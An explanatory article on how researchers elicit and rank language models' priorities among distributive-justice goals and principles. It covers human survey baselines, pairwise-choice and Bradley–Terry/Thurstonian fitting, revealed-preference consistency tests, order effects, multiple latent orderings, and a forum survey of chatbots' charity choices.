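# How language models rank competing priorities in distributive-justice dilemmas

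## What is being ranked: goals, principles and people

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that deals with who should get what when there is not enough for everyone. For example, a city that could expand its clinics, improve its schools or give cash to its poorest residents, but cannot afford all three, must decide which should come first. Researchers now put questions like this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and try to turn the answers into a ranking. Part of the reason is practical. As Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair Like Us?*, people increasingly use these models to support decisions, and the models, unlike older decision software, do not follow explicit rules that anyone can audit.

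The city has to rank distributive goals, which are social aims that compete for the same resources, such as healthcare, education and reducing inequality. A researcher could instead ask about distributive principles, the rules for who should get what, such as equal shares or the greatest total benefit. A dilemma can also require ranking people who need the same good. Once the city has chosen the clinics, for example, someone still has to decide which of two patients gets the last appointment.

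Studies often confuse these three rankings because an answer to one question looks like an answer to another, though it usually isn't. A model may pick the clinics because they would save the most years of life or because sick residents have the most urgent need, and the answer "clinics" doesn't show which. A model that always favors the greatest total benefit will pick clinics in a city with long waiting lists and schools in a city where half the children cannot read, so its ranking of goals changes even though its principle doesn't. Reducing inequality is especially confusing because it is a goal on many lists and also sounds like the principle of equality. But total benefit alone can justify the cash, if a hundred dollars does more for a poor household than for a rich one. A study that finds healthcare on top therefore doesn't contradict one that finds equality on top.

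### Five principles and three plans

Five principles recur in this literature. Equality means giving everyone the same share. Need means giving priority to those who lack something essential. Efficiency means choosing the distribution with the largest total benefit, though economists also use the word for a weaker condition, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Maximin means choosing the distribution that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Desert means giving more to people who contributed more or worked harder.

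These principles disagree even in very small problems. Suppose a city has three plans, and each would bring the following benefits to three groups of residents of equal size:

| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 12 | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Third | 20 | 14 | 11 | 45 | 11 |

The first plan is best by the standard of equality, the second by efficiency and the third by maximin. Choosing the first plan for its equality would leave every group worse off than under the third.

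These numbers are not enough to choose a plan by need or desert, because need depends on how badly off each group was to begin with and desert depends on what each group has done. Starting points can also change which plan maximin selects. If the groups start at 5, 20 and 40, the worst-off group ends up at 15 under the first plan, 32 under the second and 25 under the third. Maximin applied to these final positions selects the second plan, as efficiency does. If a question omits the starting points, the model has to assume them.

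Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, uses a medical example to make the point that a single word, "equity", can cover conflicting principles. As a numerical illustration, suppose a treatment cures 80 percent of treated patients in one group and 40 percent in another. If doctors treat half of each group, 40 in every hundred recover in the first and 20 in the second. To get 20 recoveries per hundred in both, they would have to treat 25 per hundred in the first and 50 in the second. Unless they treat nobody, they cannot equalise both treatment and recovery rates. Manski also distinguishes equal chances from equal results. The Vietnam draft lottery gave men the same chance of being called up, but only some were sent.

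Philosophers have tried to settle such conflicts by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined them behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their wealth, abilities and social status. He argued that they would choose by maximin, because they have no sound basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position. The economist John Harsanyi gave each chooser an equal chance of being anybody, so they would maximise the average benefit. Of the three plans, Rawls's choosers would pick the third, which has the highest minimum (11), and Harsanyi's would pick the second, which has the highest average (16 against 15). Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), added that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*,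 attributes the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a technical mistake by either man. That seems right, because whether to let the choosers assume equal chances is itself a moral question. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so his theory is not refuted when a model ignores maximin in dividing a hospital budget.

### People change principle with the case

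In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) found that people do not hold to a single one of these principles, which makes it harder to compare models with people. They attached a short problem to the entrance examination of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados must go to two men, Jones and Smith, who want them only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. If Jones takes all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, the total reaches its maximum of 1,800 milligrams, but Jones gets twice as much as Smith. If Smith also gets four of the grapefruit, each man gets 800 milligrams. Of 163 respondents, 82 percent called this second division the most just, and 2 percent preferred the larger total.

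The two researchers then kept the numbers and changed the story. Now Jones simply likes grapefruit and would pay up to a dollar a pound for them, while he detests avocados. Smith likes both and would pay up to 50 cents. Support for equal benefit dropped to 28 percent, and the largest total came first with 35 percent. In another version the men differed only in what they believed about the vitamin content of the fruit, and a third of respondents just split the fruit evenly. Each respondent saw one version:

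| What separates the two men | Smith's figure per fruit | Respondents | Same fruit for each | Equal benefit (maximin) | Largest total (efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 50 mg | 163 | 8% | 82% | 2% |
| Need | 20 mg | 146 | 4% | 82% | 3% |
| Need | 9.1 mg | 52 | 17% | 38% | 12% |
| Taste | 50 cents | 122 | 9% | 28% | 35% |
| Taste | 20 cents | 102 | 12% | 6% | 47% |
| Belief | 50 mg | 145 | 34% | 51% | 7% |

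The remaining respondents chose divisions in between. The three rows on need also give a rough idea of how much total benefit people will give up for maximin. When Smith gets 50 milligrams per fruit, equal benefit reduces the total by 11 percent from the largest possible. At 20 milligrams the loss is 44 percent, and support for maximin does not change. At 9.1 milligrams the loss is 69 percent and support falls by more than half, though this group had only 52 members. Few of those who abandoned maximin chose the most efficient division instead. More of them (27 percent of the group) chose a compromise in which each man gets six grapefruit and Smith gets all the avocados.

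The comparison between need and taste is imperfect because the taste version uses dollars instead of milligrams, and some respondents may have doubted that a dollar's worth of liking means the same for both men. The first result still looks reliable, because two groups of economists and economics students, one in the United States and one in Israel, gave almost the same answers to that question.

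Konow (2003), in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, reviewed several decades of such studies and concluded that people weigh three principles against each other: need, efficiency and desert (which he calls equity), with weights that depend on the case. His earlier article, *Fair and Square* (2001), distinguishes context-dependent justice, in which the same few principles operate everywhere but how they apply depends on the facts, from context-specific justice, in which there are only local rules, such as one set for kidneys and another for wages. Konow holds the first view. Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubted that any sweeping theory would be adequate. Konow replied that many of their problems were probably too complicated for respondents to judge by moral intuition.

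Some of the evidence in Konow's review comes from his own questionnaires. In one case, two employees each earn $50,000 until the hard-working one gets a $10,000 raise and the lazy one takes a $1,000 cut. Of 177 respondents, 80 percent called this fair, although it ends an equal division and lowers the lowest salary to $49,000, violating both equality and maximin. In another case, respondents' views of a chief executive's annual salary of $9 million depended on whose pay it was compared with. When the text compared it with the pay of other chief executives, 70 percent found it fair, but 43 percent did when the comparison was with the company's average worker.

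Konow also doubts that equality is a principle in its own right. He argues that people default to equal shares when they know nothing about need, effort or contribution that would justify unequal ones. Similarly, if a researcher describes the recipients to a model only as A and B, an even split is weak evidence of what the model would recommend if the prompt also described A as hungry.

### What people say, choose, decide and spend

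Researchers usually compare a model's answers with human answers or records of human decisions. These baselines are of very different kinds.

Surveys about imagined cases give the most direct evidence of impartial judgement, because the respondents have nothing to gain. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel concede that they have no evidence that their respondents would divide real fruit the way they divided it on paper. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Konow describes a study by Lisa Ordóñez and Barbara Mellers in which 150 students compared imaginary societies. How closely pay followed work mattered most when the students chose the fairer society, but the minimum salary mattered most when they chose one to live in. A model's answers therefore need to be compared with those of people who were asked the same kind of question, whether about what is "fair" or what the government "should"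 do.

Experiments record what people choose when money is at stake, so self-interest can affect the results. James Andreoni and John Miller had 176 people divide money between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much the stranger gained for each dollar given up. By Konow's account, about 47 percent kept nearly everything, 30 percent tended towards equal splits and 22 percent towards the largest total. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tried to remove self-interest by imitating the veil of ignorance. Groups of five students had to agree on a rule for distributing income before a random draw assigned them to income classes. The vast majority of groups chose the highest average income with a floor under the lowest income. One group out of 81 chose Rawls's rule, but the result doesn't fully support Harsanyi either, because most groups wanted a floor.

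The closest comparisons give models and people the same cases. Han and colleagues took the answers of 150 people and paired each person with a run of the model, which got the same ten questions in the same order and with the same information. In these cases, the respondent is one of four pirates and receives part of a treasure, so respondents who complain about their share may think it unfair or may just want more.

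Official decisions are a different kind of baseline. A housing officer works under eligibility rules, with incomplete files and only the flats that are empty that week. The record shows what the officer did within those limits, but the officer may well think the rules unjust. Such rules also tend to be compromises. The American point system for kidneys, as the economist H. Peyton Young described it in the 1990s, gave weight to the likely success of the transplant, the lack of alternatives such as dialysis and the bad luck of being hard to match. A surgeon who follows the points applies somebody else's mixture of efficiency, need and compensation for misfortune.

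Government spending reflects moral judgement even less. A health budget grows when the population ages or drug prices rise, whether or not anyone has come to value health more. Spending on pensions and debt follows from promises that earlier governments made. A city may spend nothing on hospitals because the national government runs them. Total spending also differs from what a government would do with more money. A council that spends 60 percent of its budget on schools and 10 percent on clinics could consistently hold that the next million should go to clinics, because the schools already have enough. The choice between clinics, schools and cash is about that next million, so whether a model's ranking matches the spending record doesn't show whether its moral judgement is good.

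### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the program again until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing to predict text. They then shape how it answers through post-training, which relies partly on people's ratings of its replies. Post-training strongly affects whether a model asked to choose among clinics, schools and cash names one, reviews the merits of all three or declines to choose.

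The prompt is the text given to the model. It contains the question and often instructions, such as to reply with a single word. To get a ranking, researchers may ask for a complete order or for a choice between two options at a time. Either way, they infer the priorities from the answers, because the model contains no list of priorities they could look up.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the software usually picks the next word at random, in line with the computed probabilities. If "clinics" has a probability of 60 percent, "schools" 30 and "cash" 10, a hundred runs will produce them roughly 60, 30 and 10 times, so a single run reveals little about the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word. Han and colleagues used zero wherever a model offered the setting and the provider's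 default elsewhere. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers largely repeatable, although small numerical differences between computer runs can still change the answer when two words are almost equally probable. It also hides how strongly a model favors an answer, since a model at 60 percent for "clinics" and a model at 99 percent will both answer "clinics" every time. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer add more randomness, because one early word can change the rest of the argument.

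Rewording the prompt or reordering the options can change the probabilities themselves, and repeated runs of the original prompt won't reveal this.

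## From answers to a ranking: the methods and their assumptions

MoralChoice, an early survey designed for language models, contains 1,367 short moral scenarios with two possible actions each. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put them to 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, they estimated each action's probability, or "action likelihood", by adding up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. For example, "A", "Action 1" and "I would wait" all count towards waiting for a pedestrian. Many companies don't disclose these probabilities, so the researchers sampled replies and counted them. They also asked each question in six forms (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders) and averaged the results. Most models chose the clearly better action when there was one. In the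 680 ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, though some had clear preferences.

This gives a probability for each scenario but no ranking. To rank healthcare, education and reducing inequality, a researcher must ask the model to compare them, and the format of the question affects what the ranking means.

### Lists and ratings

Asking for the whole order in one reply takes the fewest queries, but the list doesn't show how far apart the options are or whether the model's choices are inconsistent. A model that picks clinics over schools, schools over cash and cash over clinics still has to list the three in some order. The order of the options in the prompt may also influence the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, shuffled seven variants of a statement and labelled them with neutral letters before having a model sort them from least to most preferable.

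They then compared the model's order with the intended one by rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of options. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders and divides by the number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. Seven options make 21 pairs, so swapping two neighbors gives (20 − 1)/21, or 0.90. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between an option's positions in the two rankings of n options:

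ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The same swap gives 0.96. With only three options, a swap of neighbors lowers tau to 0.33 and rho to 0.5, and two random rankings agree perfectly one time in six. A high correlation between two short lists of goals is therefore weak evidence. Both measures also penalize a swap of the top two options as much as a swap of the bottom two, which is a drawback when the question is what should come first.

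A researcher can instead have the model rate each option separately, say from 0 to 10. Ratings can show that two options are close, but they remove the scarcity that makes the question a dilemma, since a model may give all three goals a 9. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than pairwise comparisons, but that the same rating can mean different things to different evaluators. An 8 from one model may therefore not equal an 8 from another. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), one round of ratings took 2,400 calls to a model, while pairwise comparison took 32,000. But the prompt had to define the scale and steer the model away from the middle, because otherwise the ratings clustered between 5 and 7. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, an online write-up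 about how models rate different tasks, reports that ratings also differed between free-form replies and replies in a fixed format.

### Dividing a sum, once and at changing prices

Another method is to have the model divide a fixed sum, such as 100 points or a public budget, as researchers have done with Spanish and German budgets. If healthcare gets 50 points, education 40 and reducing inequality 10, those shares may reflect what each goal costs as well as how much it matters, so they can't be read directly as a ranking with distances between the goals. A city may consider a vaccination campaign its most urgent task but give it 2 percent of the budget, because it costs no more than that, and spend 40 percent on school buildings. A reader cannot separate cost from importance unless the prompt states what the money buys. Because the total is fixed, a model that finds a new reason to spend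 on clinics also has to cut something else, such as schools, and will then seem to value schools less than before.

Economists get around the cost problem by changing the prices and asking again. Suppose a model has $12 million to spend for a city. In the first year a clinic costs $1 million and a school $2 million, and the model buys two clinics and five schools. In the second year the prices are swapped, and it buys five clinics and two schools. Each purchase uses the whole budget, but in each year the model could have bought the other year's combination for $9 million and had $3 million left. If more clinics and schools are always better than fewer, no consistent ranking of the combinations explains both choices.

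The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such contradictions. Choosing X when Y was affordable reveals that the chooser likes X at least as much as Y, and these relations can form a chain, from X to Y and from Y to Z. Under the axiom, someone whose choices rank X at least as high as Z, directly or through a chain, never picks Z when X would have cost strictly less than the budget. By Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they maximise some utility function, which gives each combination a numerical score. To grade violations, economists calculate how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the example, the budgets must shrink to 9/12 of their size, which gives an index of 0.75, where 1 is perfect consistency.

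Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this test to choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. For sharing, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes 25 rounds in which the model divides 100 points between itself and another agent at changing exchange rates. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that the average index for GPT-3.5 exceeded 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people in comparable experiments, and that these tests involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. The index does not measure fairness, since a model that kept all the points for itself at every exchange rate would score 1.

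In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) extended the method to moral questions, such as whether society may restrict individual freedom to improve overall welfare. Each of 39 models answered the same five questions in 161 rounds. In every round, it chose one of 100 ready-made combinations of answers, which Seror supplied because models often make arithmetic errors when they must satisfy a constraint themselves. Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated respondents who picked at random from the same lists. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have met this threshold, so chance alone does not explain the result. Still, the threshold is fairly low, and 32 models did not meet it.

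The contrast with GPT-3.5's near-perfect index is smaller than it looks. That model's test, with two goods and a few budgets, left little room for contradictions, while Seror's random lists may omit the answer a consistent model would have picked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to a more basic problem, which is that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while in these tests the prompt only stands in for a budget.

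### Pairwise choice: a worked example

Most recent studies use forced choice, usually between two options at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two outcomes to a model, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply only "A" or "B". Forced choice needs no rating scale and prevents the model from calling everything important. But it requires many questions, because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 queries.

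Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between each pair of three goals 20 times, ten times in each order. The model picks healthcare over education 14 times, education over inequality 12 times and healthcare over inequality 15 times. Each goal appears in 40 comparisons. Healthcare wins 14 + 15 = 29 of them, a win rate of 72.5 percent. Education wins 6 + 12 = 18, or 45 percent, and inequality wins 8 + 5 = 13, or 32.5 percent.

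Win rates depend on the opposition, so they are misleading when some options meet weaker opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each option one score. If the scores of A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The odds of A beating B are therefore eᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1, and their logarithm, the log-odds, is simply a − b. This is a strong assumption, because log-odds then have to add up. Healthcare beat education at odds of 14 to 6, and education beat inequality at 12 to 8. Multiplying the odds gives 3.5 to 1 for healthcare against inequality, a log-odds of 1.25. The observed odds were 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, a log-odds of 1.10. A single set of scores can't reproduce all three results exactly, so the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, spreads the discrepancy over the three pairs. If inequality gets a score of 0, education gets 0.36 and healthcare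 1.16:

| Pair | Observed wins of the first goal | Predicted wins | Observed log-odds | Predicted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare against education | 14 of 20 | 13.8 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Education against inequality | 12 of 20 | 11.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Healthcare against inequality | 15 of 20 | 15.2 | 1.10 | 1.16 |

The fit is very good, and the ranking matches the ranking by win rate, as it must when every pair comes up equally often. But with only 20 questions per pair, education's lead over inequality may be chance. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

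A win rate also measures how consistently a model picks an option, not how strongly it prefers it. A model that slightly but steadily favours clinics over schools will pick clinics 20 times out of 20, and so will a model that treats schools as worthless by comparison. The scores only rank the goals and don't show how much money each should get.

A researcher can also leave the goals unnamed and infer them from what the model does in a story. In the protocol from *Mind the Gap* (2026), a model first chooses between values presented in pairs, without a story, and then between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each chosen action counts as a win for every value that supports it. The stories are closer to real decisions, but a value can rank higher in the dilemmas merely because it tends to accompany actions the model picks for other reasons.

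### What the average conceals

Healthcare's 14 wins over education could be seven out of ten in each prompt order, or ten out of ten when healthcare comes first and four out of ten when it comes second. Both splits give healthcare a 70 percent win rate and the same Bradley–Terry score. In the uneven split, however, the model picked the goal listed first in 16 of 20 answers. A study that used only one order would have reported a unanimous preference for healthcare if healthcare came first, or a narrow preference for education if education did.

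Scherrer and colleagues' measure of question-form consistency separates the two cases. It is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each form of a question and the average over all forms. With base-2 logarithms, seven and seven wins give 1, ten and four give 0.60, and a model that always picks the first option gets 0.

Mazeika and colleagues take a more favorable view of order effects, arguing that a model with no preference must still answer, and that always answering "A" is its way of expressing indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted scores better at predicting other choices. This is good evidence for averaging, but less so for indifference, because averaging would improve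 the predictions just as well if the first position overrode a weak preference. The distinction between indifference and a weak preference matters for a ranking of goals, because closely matched goals are the ones whose order is in doubt.

Repeating a question adds information only if the answers can vary. Mazeika and colleagues asked most prompts ten times at a temperature of 1. Ajayi and colleagues used the design of the worked example, with ten trials in each order, but at a temperature of zero. The ten trials in each order should be almost identical at that setting, so the twenty answers contain little more information than two.

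### Refusals, ties and free text

The instruction to reply "A" or "B" leaves no room for "neither", "both equally" or "it depends on the city". Some models give such answers anyway, and the researcher must decide how to count them. Suppose a model asked 20 times about healthcare and education picks healthcare nine times and education three times, and declines to choose eight times. Ajayi and colleagues leave unusable replies out of the denominator, which would put healthcare at 9/12, or 75 percent. Counting each refusal as half a vote for each option gives 13/20, or 65 percent. Counting refusals as a separate result gives 45 percent for healthcare, 15 for education and 40 for no choice. Only the last method shows that the model often declined to rank the two, which may be the most important finding for a moral question. Seror tried up to three times to get an answer before marking the round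 as missing.

Few ranking methods allow ties. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) uses pairwise answers to build rankings in which several options can share a rank. When ties aren't allowed, a win rate near 50 percent may reflect indifference, random choice, an order effect or strong reasons on both sides.

Free text doesn't force the model to pick an option, but a person or program must then decide which option each reply favors. Scherrer and colleagues needed a rule to match each reply to an action. A reply such as "Both matter, but the clinics cannot wait" could count as choosing the clinics or as refusing to choose, and a rule that looks for the first option mentioned would misclassify many replies. Careful replies are the hardest to classify, so discarding the unclear ones would make the model look more decisive than it was.

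### Scores that vary, and cycles

The method in *Utility Engineering* rests on a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose 1927 paper, as MIT News' *When predicting preferences it pays to consider power of three* explains, laid the groundwork for what researchers now call random utility models. Under these models an option's value is not quite fixed but varies from one choice to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, each outcome has a bell curve of possible values with its own mean μ and its own standard deviation σ. For every answer, the model in effect draws one value from each of the two curves and picks the higher, so

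P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If all three goals had the same σ, the results for healthcare against education and for education against inequality would imply 15.6 wins for healthcare over inequality, just as under Bradley–Terry. The separate σ for each outcome makes the model more flexible. With three goals it has more adjustable numbers than there are win rates to explain, so a good fit would prove nothing. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, fitted the curves to part of the answers and tested them on the rest. The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its choices.

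They also counted circular triads, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These violate transitivity, so no ranking of the three options fits them. Random answers would make a quarter of all triads circular, but in the largest of their 23 models the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent. However, their outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and cycles are unlikely among options that differ so much. A list of healthcare, education and inequality is a harder test. The order of options in the prompt can also matter, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checks each order separately for triads that violate transitivity.

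Answers can be irregular without forming a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as both of those win rates. The worked example meets this requirement because healthcare's win rate against inequality is 75 percent, and the other two are 70 and 60 percent. If healthcare had beaten inequality only 13 times (65 percent), the ranking would have stayed the same, but the answers would have violated the requirement. Bradley–Terry always satisfies the requirement because a larger difference in scores produces a higher win rate.

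### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this requirement to test whether a model has a single ranking. They gave four tasks, each with 50 items, to seven openly available models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine, a survey on self-driving cars), the larger of two American cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, and the researchers discarded answers they couldn't parse.

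For each set of three items, they measured how far the win rate of the strongest against the weakest fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Some shortfall is inevitable in a finite sample. To estimate how much, they found the closest pattern that a single ranking with random noise could produce, simulated 1,000 data sets from it and compared their shortfalls with those in the real answers. In nearly all cases, the real answers fell further short than the simulated ones. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

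Mixing different wordings and orders can produce such patterns, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained in every combination they report, but its size varied a lot. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B showed an excess of only 0.02 percentage points per set of three, while on the Moral Machine the typical excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 points.

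Chawla and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that this rules out any single ranking with noise, including the Thurstonian models of *Utility Engineering*. Strong stochastic transitivity follows when the noise is equally large for all options, but Mazeika and colleagues let it differ. Suppose healthcare, education and inequality have mean values of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. Healthcare then beats education 92 percent of the time but beats inequality only 69 percent of the time, which violates the requirement even though the ranking is clear. No choice of standard deviations, however, can produce a cycle such as the one with the athlete.

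As an alternative, the researchers propose that a model contains several orderings, up to five, and draws one before each answer, each with its own probability. It then answers according to a Bradley–Terry model for that ordering, except that some answers are random, with either option equally likely. Orderings that are each consistent can produce a cycle when combined, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in the eighteenth century. If a model ranks healthcare above education above inequality in a third of its answers, education above inequality above healthcare in another third, and inequality above healthcare above education in the rest, then healthcare beats education, education beats inequality, and inequality beats healthcare, each two times out of three.

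For the Moral Machine, the table sets the excess irregularity beside the effective number of orderings, which equals 2 when two orderings are equally common and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates:

| Model | Excess irregularity (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 |
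| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 |

In these two columns, more orderings do not always go with more irregularity. GPT-OSS 20B is the most regular model but has nearly four orderings, while Gemma 4 31B has only one and is still more irregular than a single ranking with equal noise would allow. Multiple orderings therefore can't fully explain the irregularity. The exact counts should also be treated with caution, because in simulations the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but was less accurate with five, and the estimate for Qwen 2.5 14B did not converge properly.

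Predictive accuracy is a better test than the number of orderings found. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted both kinds of model to the rest and compared their errors on the hidden pairs. In most cases, several orderings predicted at least as well as one. The gains, which the paper plots without giving figures, were largest for the Moral Machine and the half-lives and small or absent for jokes and cities. Yet the method found more than one ordering for jokes in five of the seven language models and for cities in four. An extra ordering that doesn't improve predictions may be an artefact of the fitting.

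A second ordering doesn't have to reflect a second moral outlook, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which is plainly inconsistency about Denver rather than a moral view. Human answers to the Moral Machine also split into more than one ordering, but they come from many people, whereas the model's answers all come from one program. The main human ordering, with 59 percent of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, favors doctors and executives.

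A single published ranking can still be useful. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted one Thurstonian ranking per subject to each of seven models. The rankings predicted the winner in 94 percent of held-out comparisons, and in 92 percent of those between political policies. This is compatible with the irregularities, because a ranking can predict nearly every winner even if a minority of the win rates do not fit it. However, the rankings did not predict the quality of the models' work. When Zhou and Ackerman promised to fund an outcome that the model ranked highly if its essay or translation won a competition, judges preferred the result to work done for a low-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

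A single ranking doesn't show whether it describes most answers or only their average. Suppose a model puts healthcare first in 70 percent of its runs and education first in the others. The published ranking puts healthcare first, but three in ten users get the opposite advice. Two models can also share a published ranking but differ in the separate orderings behind it. On the Moral Machine, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B agree overall, although some of their separate orderings conflict.

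Chawla and colleagues did not test distributive goals or the largest commercial models, so their results don't refute any particular ranking of healthcare, education and inequality. But the results do imply that researchers who report only a final ranking have assumed that a single ranking exists. To check that assumption, readers need the win rate for every pair under each presentation order and wording, along with the number of refusals.

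## Asking models directly what should come first

The simplest way to learn a model's priorities is to ask an open question and see what it names first. On 9 May 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked ten configurations of leading chatbots, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) reports that eight of the ten put effective global health first, while GPT 5.4 put it second and Grok 4.1 put it fourth. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them favor cheap, well-tested health programs in poor countries, better treatment of farm animals, and work to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or disasters caused by AI.

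The ten configurations come from seven models, because the author ran GPT 5.5 at two reasoning levels and Gemini 3 at three. The eight first places therefore come from only five models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### How free text became a ranking

The chatbots replied in free text, so the author had to turn each reply into a ranking. The author kept a reply's own ranking if it gave one and otherwise ranked causes by order of mention. The author also grouped charities into causes. A reply that suggested "AMF, Deworm the World, or The Humane League" would count as ranking global health first (the Against Malaria Foundation and a deworming program) and animal welfare second. The author concedes that some of these groupings were arbitrary. Order of mention is also weak evidence of priority, since a list joined by "or" may present the charities as equally good.

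The table gives the rank of each coded cause. A dash means the cause was absent, and 2.5 marks a tie for second place. The last column comes from a second question, about the morally best jobs.

| Configuration | Global health | Animal welfare | AI risk | Other catastrophic risks | Causes named | Global health among jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (adaptive) | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |
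| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (adaptive) | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (extended) | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
| GPT 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | 2 | – | – | 2 | – |
| GPT 5.5 (extended) | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4 (thinking) | 2 | – | – | – | 3 | – |
| Gemini 3 (fast) | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| Gemini 3 (thinking) | 1 | – | 4 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 (pro) | 1 | – | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | – |
| Grok 4.1 (fast) | 4 | – | 3 | – | 4 | 7 |

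The coding has no category for education or for inequality within a country, so it cannot show how models rank those goals. Of the 36 causes named in the replies, 14 fall outside the four coded categories, including whatever GPT 5.4 put ahead of global health.

The author also scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how openly it relied on effective altruism. Five replies used its principles (two of them by name), two cited a related framework or organization, and three did neither. The author considers even these three fairly close to the movement's views, partly because two of them rank AI risk "highly". That is generous, since one ranked AI risk third of four causes and the other ranked it last of four.

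The question about jobs produced a very different order. At first the models gave vague answers, so the author added that people disagree and told them to pick an answer using their best judgment. Global health then came first in one reply and was missing from five, while seven replies put work on AI risk at or near the top. The two orders may be consistent, since a malaria program may need money more than another employee, while research on AI risk may need another employee more than money. But "global health first" describes only what these models would do with a donation, not how they rank causes in general.

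### Wording, personal settings and chance

Five days later, the author added a caveat that the results depended more on the prompt than they first seemed to. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, had asked the free versions of three chatbots what they would do with some money to give away, addressing each by name. On the scale from 0 to 3, ChatGPT's reply scored 1, Claude's 2 and Gemini's 0. The author traced most of the difference to the free version of ChatGPT, which reasons less before it answers, and some to including the chatbot's name and asking "what would you do with it" instead of "where would you give it". The post doesn't report how these replies ranked causes, so global health may still have come first.

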